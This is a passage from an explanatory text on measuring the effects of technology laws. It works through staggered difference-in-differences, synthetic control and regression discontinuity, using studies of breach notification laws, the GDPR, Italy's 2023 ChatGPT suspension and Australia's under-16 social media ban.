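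Vaaler and Greenwood also ran Goodman-Bacon's decomposition on the estimate for records, +0.147 on the log scale. Only 15% of the weight falls on comparisons between adopters and states that had no law yet, and these give −1.52, or about 78% fewer records. The other 85% falls on "forbidden" comparisons with states that already had a law, which give +0.59 and +0.24. They conclude that there is no weighting problem. But the estimate is a reason for concern, because it depends heavily on forbidden comparisons and the sound ones have the opposite sign.

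This doesn't show that the laws worked. The number of exposed records in a state can go from almost none to millions, so −1.52 may be mostly noise. Vaaler and Greenwood also applied the Callaway–Sant'Anna method, which leaves out the forbidden comparisons, and again saw no clear fall in records. That is better evidence for their conclusion, but it is weak evidence about long-run effects. By their dates, only New Mexico, Alabama and South Dakota still had no law after 2014, so comparisons a decade after the 2005 laws rest on those three states. The data also begin in 2005, when about a dozen states already had laws or were adopting them, so there are no earlier years to compare with for those states.

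The outcome is also hard to interpret because a notification law makes breaches more visible, so recorded breaches may rise even if actual breaches fall. Fourteen states began publishing lists of breaches during the period, which gave the Clearinghouse more breaches to record. Vaaler and Greenwood got similar results from healthcare breaches, which mostly reach the database through other sources, and after excluding breaches reported by state attorneys general. Some large breaches may also be recorded entirely under the company's home state, although the laws apply according to where the affected customers live.

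### Breach notification laws and identity theft

In the best-known early study, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used state data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. Vaaler and Greenwood also found a significant decrease in FTC data for 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period from 2005 to 2019.

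Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used FTC reports of identity theft per 100,000 residents from 2000 onwards and looked at each provision separately. The method was a staggered version of synthetic control. It compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to match it before the provision took effect. The estimated changes in identity theft reports were:

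| Provision | Change in reports |
|---|---|
| Firms must also notify a state regulator | about −10% |
| Notification rules apply to some breaches of encrypted data | about −10% |
| Basic duty to notify customers, or a right to sue | about −3% to −5% |
| Firms must disclose even breaches they judge to be low-risk | about +5% |

The increase in the last row may not mean more theft. The FTC data are counts of reports, and someone who gets a notice may check their accounts and report a theft they would otherwise have missed. Kesari instead suggests that provisions meant to punish firms through bad publicity may backfire.

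### Breach notification laws and software updates

A company can reduce the risk of a breach by keeping its web server software up to date. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured how current this software was using archived copies of company websites, which often show its version. The full dataset covers 213,810 US companies from 2000 to 2018.

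The main analysis compares companies in California with companies elsewhere, before other states' laws began taking effect in 2005. California is then the only treated state, so there are no forbidden comparisons. To make sure the comparison companies had few Californian customers, Murciano-Goroff kept only local businesses, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, and dropped the states bordering California. The analysis starts after July 2002, when news of a security flaw led many firms to update at once.

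The law led Californian firms to use software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer. The average difference was only about a third of a month, although the most popular websites moved to software about a month newer. Murciano-Goroff notes that the estimate is a lower bound if firms elsewhere also responded to California's law. Because the comparison relies on a single treated state, anything else that changed for Californian firms at the time would count as an effect of the law.

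One reason for such a small response may be that customers don't punish breaches much. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) followed revenue at 302 stores of a US retailer for 20 weeks around the disclosure of a large breach and found no evidence of a decline. The study covers only one retailer, and a breach can bring costs other than lost sales.

### Why the studies disagree

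The estimator may explain why the fall in identity theft disappears when Vaaler and Greenwood extend their data to 2019. As more states adopt laws, the regression relies more on comparisons with states that already have them. If the early laws reduced identity theft more as time passed, those comparisons would push the estimate towards zero or above it, as in the invented example. Kesari, whose method avoids these comparisons, still finds a small reduction over two decades. But Kesari's data begin five years earlier, before the first wave of laws, so the two studies differ in more than their estimators. The laws may also have become less effective as people got used to the notices.

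The choice of estimator does not explain why results differ for breaches and identity theft, since Vaaler and Greenwood found no fall in breached records with either method. The difference in outcomes matters more here, because a notice can help someone prevent fraud after a breach even if the number of breaches stays the same. This explanation requires breaches to cause identity theft, and there is some evidence that they do. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) looked at 19 breaches of at least 10 million records each and found that reports of identity theft rose for a limited time afterwards, but not around randomly chosen placebo dates.

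The software study is also compatible with Vaaler and Greenwood's finding of no fall in breaches. Murciano-Goroff found that older server software predicts hacking, with a coefficient of 0.17 on the logarithm of the software's age. If that relationship is causal, software that is 1.8% to 2.8% newer would cut the odds of a successful hack by 0.3% to 0.5%, which is too small a change to detect in Vaaler and Greenwood's data.

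Differences between the laws explain some of the remaining disagreement. Kesari estimates that individual provisions have effects ranging from −10% to +5%, and a study that records only whether a state has a law averages over these differences. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, cited by Murciano-Goroff, found that firms encrypted more data in states whose laws exempt lost encrypted data from notification. Kesari's estimates need some caution too, because states often adopt several provisions together, as they do with privacy laws, and testing many provisions makes a chance finding more likely.

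Spillovers between states may also differ by outcome. A national company can limit notices to the states that require them, but it usually can't secure its servers for only one state's residents. If California's law made national companies improve their security, a comparison between states would miss that spillover, even with an estimator that handles staggered adoption correctly.

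## Studying a change in one jurisdiction

Every US state eventually passed a breach notification law, but many technology rules come from one country or one or two states. A comparison's result then depends heavily on which untreated places the researcher picks. The synthetic control method, which Alberto Abadie and other economists developed, makes that choice more systematic. The basic method compares a single treated jurisdiction with one weighted mix of untreated ones. Kesari's breach notification study used a staggered version.

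### How synthetic control works

Number the treated jurisdiction 1 and the untreated ones 2 to J. The estimated effect in period t is:

effect(t) = Y(1,t) − [w(2) × Y(2,t) + … + w(J) × Y(J,t)]

Y is the outcome and w(j) is the weight on jurisdiction j. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The researcher picks the weights that bring the weighted mix of jurisdictions as close as possible to the treated jurisdiction in the periods before the law, then keeps them fixed. The later path of the mix is the estimate of what would have happened without the law.

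In this invented example, one country passes a law that takes effect in year 4, and three others do not.

| Invented figures (visits per website, thousands) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the law | 20 | 24 | 28 | 27 |
| Country A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Country B | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 |
| Country C | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Half A, half B | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |

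No single country resembles the treated one, but the average of A and B matches it exactly for three years. The estimated effect is 27 − 32 = −5. An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate that weights all three countries equally is only −2.3, because visits in country C were not growing.

Weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1 keep the estimate within the range of outcomes that real places had. Without those limits, a regression can match the past by extrapolating far beyond the data. The limits also mean that no weighted average of other countries can match a country whose outcome is higher than all of theirs.

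A good match over three years could be luck. The method is more convincing when the mix follows the treated jurisdiction through many periods, including some unusual ones. Early reactions, spillovers, and other events affecting the treated jurisdiction at the same time can still bias the result.

### The placebo test

Ordinary standard errors are unreliable when only one jurisdiction has the law, so researchers often use a placebo test instead. They pretend that each untreated jurisdiction in turn passed the law, build a mix for it from the other untreated ones, and calculate its "effect". If the real law had an effect, the treated jurisdiction's estimate should be unusually large compared with these placebo estimates.

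In the example, the best mix for country C is about 44% A and 56% B. It predicts 34 for year 4, but the actual value is 26, so the placebo effect is −8. That is larger than the real estimate, but the mix matched C poorly even before the law, missing by about 3.5 in a typical year. Researchers therefore usually divide the gap after the law by the typical gap before it. The ratio is 2.3 for C, 2.0 for B and 0.7 for A. For the treated country it is infinite because the match before the law was perfect, which never happens with real data.

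The treated country ranks first of four, but it would do so a quarter of the time if the law did nothing and each country were equally likely to come first. The smallest p-value a placebo test can give is 1 divided by the number of jurisdictions, including the treated one. Reaching 5% therefore takes at least 19 untreated jurisdictions, however many people live in each.

Researchers can also keep the place the same and pretend that the law started earlier, before it could have had an effect. They then check that the estimate is close to zero.

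### The GDPR and website visits

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (Miller, Schmitt and Skiera, 2024) applied generalised synthetic control, a relative of this method, to visits to 6,286 popular websites from July 2017 to December 2019. Generalised synthetic control estimates a few patterns over time that many untreated series share, and how strongly each treated series followed them before the law. It then projects each treated series forward.

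Only visits by non-EU users to non-EU websites fall outside the GDPR, so the researchers split each site's traffic into EU and non-EU visitors where they had data on both. This gave 7,982 treated series and 1,701 comparison series. For each treated series, they picked the five comparison series from the same industry that had moved most closely with it before the law. They kept this pool small because a larger one makes it easier to fit random noise.

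Weekly visits were 4.9% lower than predicted after three months and 10.0% lower after 18 months. The smallest tenth of websites had lost 21.5% by then and the largest tenth 9.0%, while about a quarter of all sites had gained visits.

The 18-month figure is less certain than the three-month one because European web traffic had more time to diverge from American and Swiss traffic for reasons other than the GDPR. But a longer window can reveal effects that a short one misses, since users need time to change their habits. Some comparison websites changed their practices because of the GDPR, which Miller and colleagues think made their estimates too small.

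If visitors refuse tracking, recorded visits can fall even when real visits do not. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with figures from AGOF, a data provider whose counts don't depend on consent, and found no significant difference in the estimated effect.

### Synthetic difference-in-differences

Suppose the treated country in the invented example had started 30 thousand visits per website higher, with 50, 54 and 58 thousand before the law and 57 thousand after it. No weighted average of A, B and C could reach those levels. But the country would still have grown by 4 thousand a year before the law, just like the equal mix of A and B. After the law, the gap between them would have fallen from 30 thousand to 25 thousand, so the effect would again be −5 thousand.

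Synthetic difference-in-differences uses this idea. It chooses weights so that the comparison group follows the same trend as the treated group, and it allows a constant gap between them. It also weights the periods before the law, giving more weight to those that best predict the comparison group's later outcomes. The estimate is the τ that, together with the constants μ, α and β, minimises this sum over all units i and periods t:

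Σ (Y(i,t) − μ − α(i) − β(t) − τ × W(i,t))² × ω(i) × λ(t)

W is 1 for treated units after the law starts and 0 otherwise, and α and β are the unit and period constants of a two-way fixed effects regression. The formula adds the weights ω(i) and λ(t) to that regression. If all the weights are equal, it gives ordinary difference-in-differences.

*In Privacy We Trust* (Demirci, Israeli and Ascarza, 2025) used this method to study two privacy laws that took effect on 1 January 2023. One was Virginia's first broad privacy law, and the other strengthened California's existing law. The data came from an app that gives people points for uploading shopping receipts, which they can exchange for gift cards. They cover 21 weeks and 15,806 users who had joined in the first week of October 2022.

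Both laws require firms to explain what data they collect and to let people refuse its sale. Uploads rose by 9.2% in California and Virginia relative to the weighted comparison group, or about 0.38 extra receipts per user per week, although the laws could have made users warier. Demirci and colleagues think the laws increased trust, and they found no change in the app's rewards that could explain the rise. In a national spending survey that the laws don't cover, people in the two states also became more willing to answer questions and raised fewer privacy concerns.

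The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. A different estimator, which balances the groups on users' observed characteristics, gave 5.4%. The main method gave 0.59 extra receipts a week, or 14% of the earlier average, when applied to the raw number of receipts instead of its logarithm.

Demirci and colleagues also split the users by how active they had been before the laws. Uploads rose by nearly 7% in the less active half and by 0.6% in the more active half. The estimate for everyone, 9.2%, is larger than both, which would be impossible if all three used the same comparison. The method assigns new weights for each estimate, and the result evidently depends on which users get them.

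The reported standard error is tiny, but only two states changed their laws, so even with many users the study can't rule out that something else affected Californian shoppers that January. The app also showed its new privacy controls to users in every state, so the comparison users received part of the treatment.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italian internet addresses on 31 March 2023, the day after the Italian data protection authority's order. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

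The case appealed to researchers because the order came without warning, leaving firms and workers no time to prepare, and because it applied to the whole country on one day. The authority also acted because of privacy concerns, not because of anything happening to productivity in Italy. At least three research teams used the block to estimate how ChatGPT affected people's work. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern the models of spring 2023 and AI coding tools have changed greatly since.

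#### The first study of developers

Three of the papers use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every public action, which lets researchers follow developers in different countries day by day.

Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) while ChatGPT was still offline in Italy. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their main finding was that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after ChatGPT went offline, then recovered.

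The "output" in that sentence is the chance that a user published a release on a given day. A release is a packaged version of a program that others can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the average chance was 2.4% a day, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in Italy between 27–28 March and 3–4 April. The 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from about 9% to about 91%. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change, and neither group's total activity changed significantly.

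Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated 16 effects in their main analysis, covering four outcomes for two groups of users in two periods. Only the fall in releases was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect, 16 tests at the 5% level would still produce about one significant result on average, so the 50% figure is weak evidence of an effect even in those two days.

They also used generalised synthetic control, this time with EU countries as the comparison, to look for attempts to get around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the working week, use of a hard-to-block entry route to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9%.

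#### The second version

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They now had 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared 27–30 March with 3–6 April. The main outcome was whether a user did any code-related work on a given day, such as saving a change to a project. They also measured how often project owners accepted the changes that users proposed.

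The 50% drop does not appear in this version, and the ban had no significant effect on overall output. Among less experienced users (those with accounts created in 2017 or later), the chance of working on a given day rose by 8% to 9%, depending on which actions count as work, and the measure of accepted changes rose by 46%. Experienced users' output did not change significantly, although there were signs that they closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing novices down, because novices find them harder to spot. They add that the tool may simply have been a distraction.

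Kreitmeir and Raschky's own checks give reasons for doubt. They repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. Less experienced Italians again appeared to become more active, by 1.6 percentage points compared with 1.9 during the ban. The 2022 estimate does not differ significantly from zero, which they find reassuring, but it is too imprecise to rule out that most of the 2023 rise was a normal pattern before Easter.

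The increase in accepted changes is better supported, since it remains significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. But the same measure had fallen in Italy relative to the other countries in the week before the ban. Among less experienced users, the fall was about half the size of the later rise, so part of the rise may be a return to normal.

The result for all users depends on a modelling choice. Kreitmeir and Raschky allowed Italy and the comparison countries to have different straight-line trends, although they had only eight days of data. Without those trends, overall output rises by a statistically significant 5%, and the overall fall in closed issues, which was significant in the main analysis, disappears.

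#### A longer window

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from 4 February to 26 May, covering eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. They matched Italian users to similar French and Portuguese ones, and controlled for the number of working days in each country each week. They measured productivity by the weekly number of new projects, saved changes and proposed changes.

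Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 10%, and returned to normal afterwards. Among novices, defined as the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2%. More experienced groups showed no significant change. Users also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often, although that result is significant only at the 10% level.

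Trends did not differ significantly in the eight weeks before the ban, which is a much better check than a few days can provide. But the fall was uneven. Compared with the last week before the ban, Italian productivity was 7.9% lower in the first week, 2.9% lower in the second, 0.7% lower in the third and 7.4% lower in the fourth. If losing ChatGPT was the only cause, it is hard to see why the effect would almost vanish and then return.

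#### The stock market

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied company value by comparing the share returns of 228 listed Italian firms with those of 228 firms elsewhere in the EU and in the UK from 31 March to 28 April. The firms were matched by industry and had similar size and profitability. In the main definition, exposed firms were those in information or in professional, scientific and technical services, where earlier research suggested that generative AI could do more of the work.

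Exposed Italian firms did 8.7% worse than their European matches, after subtracting the same difference for less exposed firms. In those weeks, exposed firms elsewhere in Europe beat other firms by 4.7%, while those in Italy did about 4% worse than other firms. More than half of the estimate therefore reflects a rally that exposed Italian firms missed. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

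The exposed Italian firms did not regain their losses in the two months after ChatGPT returned, although share prices should recover when a ban ends. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors still feared regulation. Something else may instead have been lowering those firms' share prices. The researchers found that the same firms did not react more strongly than others when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022. Investors may also have expected bans in France, Spain and Germany, where authorities announced their own investigations of ChatGPT during April, but using only UK firms for comparison gave similar results.

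A separate analysis avoids many of these problems by comparing financial analysts who cover the same company. During the ban, analysts based in Italy were 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast for an Italian firm than analysts abroad who covered that firm. News about the company can't explain the difference, although Italian public holidays in April might explain some of it. The later journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on analysts and market information. It adds evidence from software that detects AI-generated text, which suggests that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban.

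### Why one event gave different answers

| Study | Sample | Comparison countries | Window | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | 8,193 GitHub users | Austria, France | 27–28 March against 3–4 April | Published a release that day | Down about 50% for users who list an organisation, no significant change for others |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 paper | 36,358 GitHub users | Austria, France, Spain | 27–30 March against 3–6 April | Any code-related work that day | No significant change overall, up 8–9% for less experienced users |
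| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 GitHub users | France, Portugal | 4 February to 26 May | Weekly new projects, saved changes and proposed changes | Down 6.4% overall, down 15.2% for novices |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 draft | 456 listed firms | Other EU countries, UK | 31 March to 28 April | Share returns | Exposed firms down 8.7%, no significant change in the whole market |

The stock market result is compatible with the others, because share prices reflect what investors expect over the coming years, while the GitHub data record what developers did that week. The three GitHub papers are harder to reconcile with each other, especially on novices.

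Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to show the effect of losing ChatGPT, because software projects take weeks. But they also find a fall of 7.9% between the last week before the ban and the first week of it. The 2024 paper compares almost the same two weeks and finds no fall, so the length of the window can't fully explain the difference. The length of the window matters more for the first paper, whose drop in releases disappeared when the researchers looked at the next three working days.

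The studies also measure different outcomes. In the 2024 paper, a developer who saves one change on a day instead of ten counts as equally active, but Bonabi and colleagues count that developer as much less productive. The 2024 measure could hide a fall in output, but Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted actions and still found an increase among less experienced users. The two teams also define inexperience differently. One uses the newer half of accounts and the other uses the newest quarter.

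The timing of Easter is a more serious concern. It fell on 9 April, at the end of the first full week of the ban, and countries observe it differently. Thursday 6 April was a public holiday in most of Spain, so Italian developers may have looked more active because Spanish ones were away. Dropping each comparison country in turn did not change the 2024 results much, which suggests that Spain alone isn't responsible. Kreitmeir and Raschky left out Good Friday because they took it to be a public holiday in all four countries, but in Italy it is a normal working day.

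Bonabi and colleagues adjust for holidays, but the adjustment is as large as the effect they are looking for. In their model, one extra working day raises weekly productivity by 6.9%. The fourth week of the ban included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. In 2023 it fell on a Tuesday, which meant many Italians could take the Monday off for a four-day weekend. A count of official working days leaves out those extra days off, which may explain why the estimated effect returned in that week.

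Some Italians also kept using ChatGPT. If a third of the developers got around the block, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 9.6% among those who lost access. Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by measuring only the first week, when they expected few people to have a VPN, and found a fall of 8.7%. But the first paper on the ban found that searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so this check may not work well.

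Substitutes could have had the same effect. The 2024 paper describes the chatbots Claude and Bard as still available to Italians, but Bonabi and colleagues report that neither had launched in the EU. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, did remain available. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% in projects written in other languages. They treat the two falls as similar, and the difference is well within the margin of error, but switching to Copilot would also produce a smaller fall in the supported languages.

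All three GitHub papers calculate their standard errors as if uncertainty came mainly from differences between individual users, and with tens of thousands of users, those standard errors are small. But the ban affected one country, and a holiday or local event can change the activity of all its developers at once. With two or three comparison countries, a placebo test by country could never give a p-value below 25%.

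### What a reader can conclude

The claim that the ChatGPT ban halved developers' output isn't supported, and its authors dropped it. The evidence that novices gained from losing access is also weak, because a similar rise appeared before Easter 2022. More plausibly, the ban caused a small, temporary fall in coding activity, perhaps larger among new users. The evidence for this comes mainly from one study, whose largest effects appear in weeks with holidays.

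Even a precise estimate would answer a narrow question. Bonabi and colleagues measured what happened when people suddenly lost a tool they were used to, though they describe the result as showing that access to ChatGPT raises productivity by 6.4%. Part of the drop in productivity may come from the time it takes to go back to older ways of working, which would not affect a country that had never had ChatGPT. A permanent ban might also have different effects, because people would have more reason to find substitutes or get a VPN.

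The data could support a stronger test than any in the three GitHub papers. GitHub has users in nearly every country, so a researcher could repeat the analysis for dozens of countries that kept ChatGPT, treating each as if it had banned the service on 31 March. If many of them showed changes of 6% or more, the Italian result would not be unusual.

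## Using cutoffs written into the law

The comparisons so far require places where a law does not apply. If the law is nationwide, there are no such places inside the country, and other countries may make poor comparisons. But many laws contain a cutoff, such as a minimum age or a number of customers. People or firms just above and just below the cutoff can be nearly identical, even though the law covers only those on one side. A regression discontinuity design compares these two groups.

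### How the design works

Researchers use the term "running variable" for the quantity that determines whom a law covers. If a law bars people under 16 from social media, the running variable is age and the cutoff is the sixteenth birthday. Teenagers a week short of 16 and those a week past it live under different rules but are otherwise much alike.

Social media use rises with age, so comparing everyone below 16 with everyone above it would overstate the effect of a ban for under-16s. Suppose, as an invented example, that without a law 80% of teenagers would use social media daily when they turn 16, and that this share rises by 6 points with each year of age. If a ban cuts the share by 10 points for everyone under 16, average daily use is 64% for ages 14 and 15, and 86% for ages 16 and 17. Of that 22-point gap, 12 points come from age and 10 from the law.

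A regression discontinuity design fits one line to the data below the cutoff and another to the data above it, then compares the two lines at the cutoff itself. Here they reach it at 70% and 80%:

effect at the cutoff = (average outcome approaching 16 from below) − (average outcome approaching 16 from above) = 70 − 80 = −10

Researchers use only cases within a certain distance of the cutoff, called the bandwidth, and usually give more weight to the closest ones. A wider bandwidth makes the estimate more precise because it includes more cases, but a straight line may then fit the data badly.

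The design assumes that, without the law, the average outcome would change smoothly at the cutoff. This assumption plays the same role as parallel trends in difference-in-differences. It can hold even if use rises steeply with age, but it fails if something else also changes at 16.

The estimate applies only at the cutoff. A ban might barely affect 15-year-olds, who already have accounts and friends online, but keep many 11-year-olds from ever joining. The design can't detect the effect on 11-year-olds.

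### When firms choose their side of the cutoff

Technology laws often have size thresholds, such as the 35,000 consumers in Delaware's privacy law, and a researcher could compare firms just below the threshold with firms just above it. But a firm can delete old records or turn away customers to stay below it, and the firms that do this are probably those with the most to lose from the law.

In an invented example, 100 firms sit just below a law's size threshold and 100 just above it, and each group averages 10 trackers per website. Thirty of the firms above the threshold, which use 20 trackers each, shrink slightly to escape the law. The remaining 70 firms above it now average 5.7 trackers, and the 130 below it average 12.3. The comparison suggests that the law removed 6.6 trackers per website, although no firm removed any.

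Economists call this pile-up "bunching". A researcher can look for it by counting firms on each side of the threshold, since a split of 130 to 70 would be unlikely to occur by chance. If there is bunching, one solution is to classify firms by their size before the law became known. Some will have changed size since then, so this estimates the effect of having been above the threshold, which is weaker than the effect of being covered by the law.

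People can't change their birth date to avoid a law with an age cutoff. Teenagers can give a platform a false birth date, but this doesn't affect the research design as long as the researcher knows their real age.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Children can still watch anything a platform shows without an account.

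Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is running a two-year evaluation of the law. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) notes that a nationwide law rules out a randomised trial and leaves no comparison group untouched by the law. The evaluation plans to compare children who comply with the restrictions with children who don't. Because children choose whether to comply, the two groups may differ in many other ways.

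Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used the law's age cutoff. They recruited 436 teenagers who would be between 12 and 16 when the law started, surveyed them shortly before that date, and followed up 408 of them about three months after it. The two main outcomes were whether the teenager had used social media every day in the past week, and time spent on it per day, on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (five hours or more).

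The running variable was age in days at the follow-up. For the daily-use outcome, a statistical procedure set a bandwidth of 225 days, which included 49 teenagers below the cutoff and 38 above. Someone 45 days from their sixteenth birthday counted four times as much as someone 180 days from it.

The estimated effect on daily use was −5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83 (P = 0.92). The estimated effect on the change in time spent was −0.35 scale points, with an interval from −1.65 to 0.96 (P = 0.60). Barnes and colleagues found insufficient evidence of a discontinuity at age 16.

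### Minus 18 points, or nothing

The raw figures look quite different. This table shows the two questions that Barnes and colleagues asked about daily use:

| Age at follow-up | Any social media: before | After | Change | A restricted platform: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51% | 49% | −2 | 60% | 52% | −8 |
| 14–15 | 78% | 69% | −9 | 77% | 65% | −12 |
| 16 and over | 80% | 89% | +9 | 89% | 85% | −4 |

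Daily use of any social media, the study's main outcome, fell 9 percentage points at ages 14–15 and rose 9 points among older teenagers. The difference-in-differences estimate is −9 − 9 = −18 points, which would be a large effect. A rough calculation from the unrounded numbers, treating the four percentages as if they came from separate samples, gives −17 points, with a 95% interval from about −31 to −4.

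Half of that estimate comes from the rise among teenagers aged 16 and over. The formula assumes that use among younger teenagers would have risen by the same amount without the law. But the rise may not be real. Before the law, 80 of the 100 older teenagers said they used social media every day, while 89 said they used at least one of the restricted platforms every day. These answers conflict unless some teenagers don't think of YouTube, for example, as social media. Using the question about restricted platforms instead gives −12 − (−4) = −8 points, less than half the first estimate.

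The regression discontinuity estimate is consistent with both numbers, because −18 and −8 lie well inside its interval. It rests on 87 teenagers instead of nearly 300, and it applies only to those close to 16. It shows very little about the size of the effect and does not prove that the ban did nothing. Barnes and colleagues say that the law may have achieved modest but meaningful reductions.

### What the study could have detected

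Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant effect if there really is one of a given size. Before collecting data, Barnes and colleagues simulated their study many times on a computer with a known effect. They assumed that daily use would differ by 45 percentage points at the cutoff, 90% on one side and 45% on the other. With 450 participants, 80% of the simulated studies detected it. (The paper puts the 90% just below 16 and the 45% just above, the reverse of what the law should do.)

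A drop from 90% to 45% would mean the law halved daily use within three months. The assumption probably comes from British evidence that visits to pornographic websites fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began, since the paper cites the same two sources for the assumption and the British figures. But a teenager who gives up social media also loses contact with friends, so a smaller effect seems more likely.

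The next table shows roughly how the planned study would have performed if the true effect were smaller. It uses the study's significance level of 2.5%, which is stricter than usual because there were two main outcomes.

| True drop in daily use | Chance of detecting it with 450 participants | Participants needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 45 points | 80% | 450 |
| 30 points | about 43% | about 1,000 |
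| 20 points | about 19% | about 2,300 |
| 10 points | about 6% | about 9,100 |

The study had much less statistical power than planned. The simulation assumed 450 participants spread evenly between ages 14 and 18, but 139 of the actual participants were 12 or 13 at follow-up, too far from the cutoff to count, and none was much over 17. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 45 points, three times what the plan required. With an error that large, an estimate would have had to be about 100 points to be significant, and daily use can't fall by more than that. Barnes and colleagues call the study underpowered and recommend recruiting more people aged 14 to 18.

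### Why 16 is an awkward cutoff

Other things also change at 16 in Australia. It is the age of consent in most states, and the age when teenagers can get a learner's driving licence and leave school or move into its senior years. Any of these changes could affect how much teenagers use social media. Barnes and colleagues also found a jump in socioeconomic status at the cutoff, which turning 16 can't cause, so the teenagers on either side may have differed by chance or because of who volunteered.

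To account for the other changes at 16, a researcher can measure the jump at that age in a year without the law and subtract it. The study's baseline survey can't provide that jump for the same teenagers, because those who had just turned 16 at the follow-up were still 15 at the baseline. The researcher would need to measure it in a different group, who turned 16 before December 2025.

A bigger problem is that some teenagers turned 16 between the start of the law and the follow-up about three months later. A teenager who was 16 and one month old at the follow-up had spent the first two months under the ban, and might have lost an account and not yet opened a new one. People closer to the cutoff had spent more similar amounts of time under the ban, and the method gives them the most weight. It therefore estimates the effect of still being under 16 in the week of the follow-up, which could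 be much smaller than the effect of three months under the ban.

### Friends on both sides

Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would have used the platforms at the same rate as the older group without the ban, about 27% of them complied (1 − 63.8 ÷ 87.1). Bursztyn and colleagues define compliance as giving up the platforms, which is stricter than the law, which only restricts accounts.

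Their figures by year of age show how much the size of the gap depends on the comparison. Use was 57% at 14, 68% at 15, 81% at 16, 87% at 17 and 91% at 18. The gap between the 14–15 and 16–18 age groups is 23 points. But extending a line through the first two figures up to the sixteenth birthday gives about 74%, and extending a line through the other three back to it gives about 79%, so the gap at the cutoff is only about 5 points.

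This is a crude calculation from five averages, and it doesn't explain why use climbs so steeply between 14 and 15. Use may simply rise with age, as it does between 16 and 18, where no ban applies. However, in a sample of 300 American teenagers, use was above 90% at every age. If the ban worked better on 14-year-olds than on 15-year-olds, the small gap at 16 would be accurate for that age but misleading about younger teenagers.

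Friendships could produce such a pattern. Bursztyn and colleagues found that, on average, 1.1 in ten of a 14-year-old's classmates are 16 or older, compared with 3.8 for 15-year-olds and 8.1 for 16-year-olds. A teenager approaching 16 therefore shares a classroom with many people who can legally use every platform, which makes leaving them less attractive.

The ban can also affect the comparison group through friendships. If many 15-year-olds left, 16-year-olds would have fewer friends to talk to online and might use the platforms less. Suppose the ban cut use by 20 points just below the cutoff and by 5 points just above it. The estimated effect would then be 15 points instead of 20. Spillovers between jurisdictions distort comparisons between countries in the same way. With compliance this low, the distortion was probably small in early 2026, but it would grow if the ban began to work.

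In a second survey, of 328 teenagers, Bursztyn and colleagues asked what share of their peers would have to comply before they would comply themselves. Banned 14- and 15-year-olds said 68% on average, but believed that about 30% were complying. The researchers used the full range of answers to estimate where compliance might settle. At a compliance rate of 27%, fewer than 27% of teenagers would be willing to comply, so some would stop complying. The share complying and the share willing to comply match at about 15%, which suggests that compliance is more likely to fall than to rise.

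That prediction depends on what teenagers say they would do, but many compliers may have had little choice. Someone whose account a platform has deleted doesn't need 68% of their friends to leave first. Stricter enforcement could therefore raise compliance whatever thresholds teenagers report. Bursztyn and Duckworth own shares in a company that makes digital wellness tools, which is relevant because the paper recommends time limits as an alternative to a ban.

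### Whether the law has been tested yet

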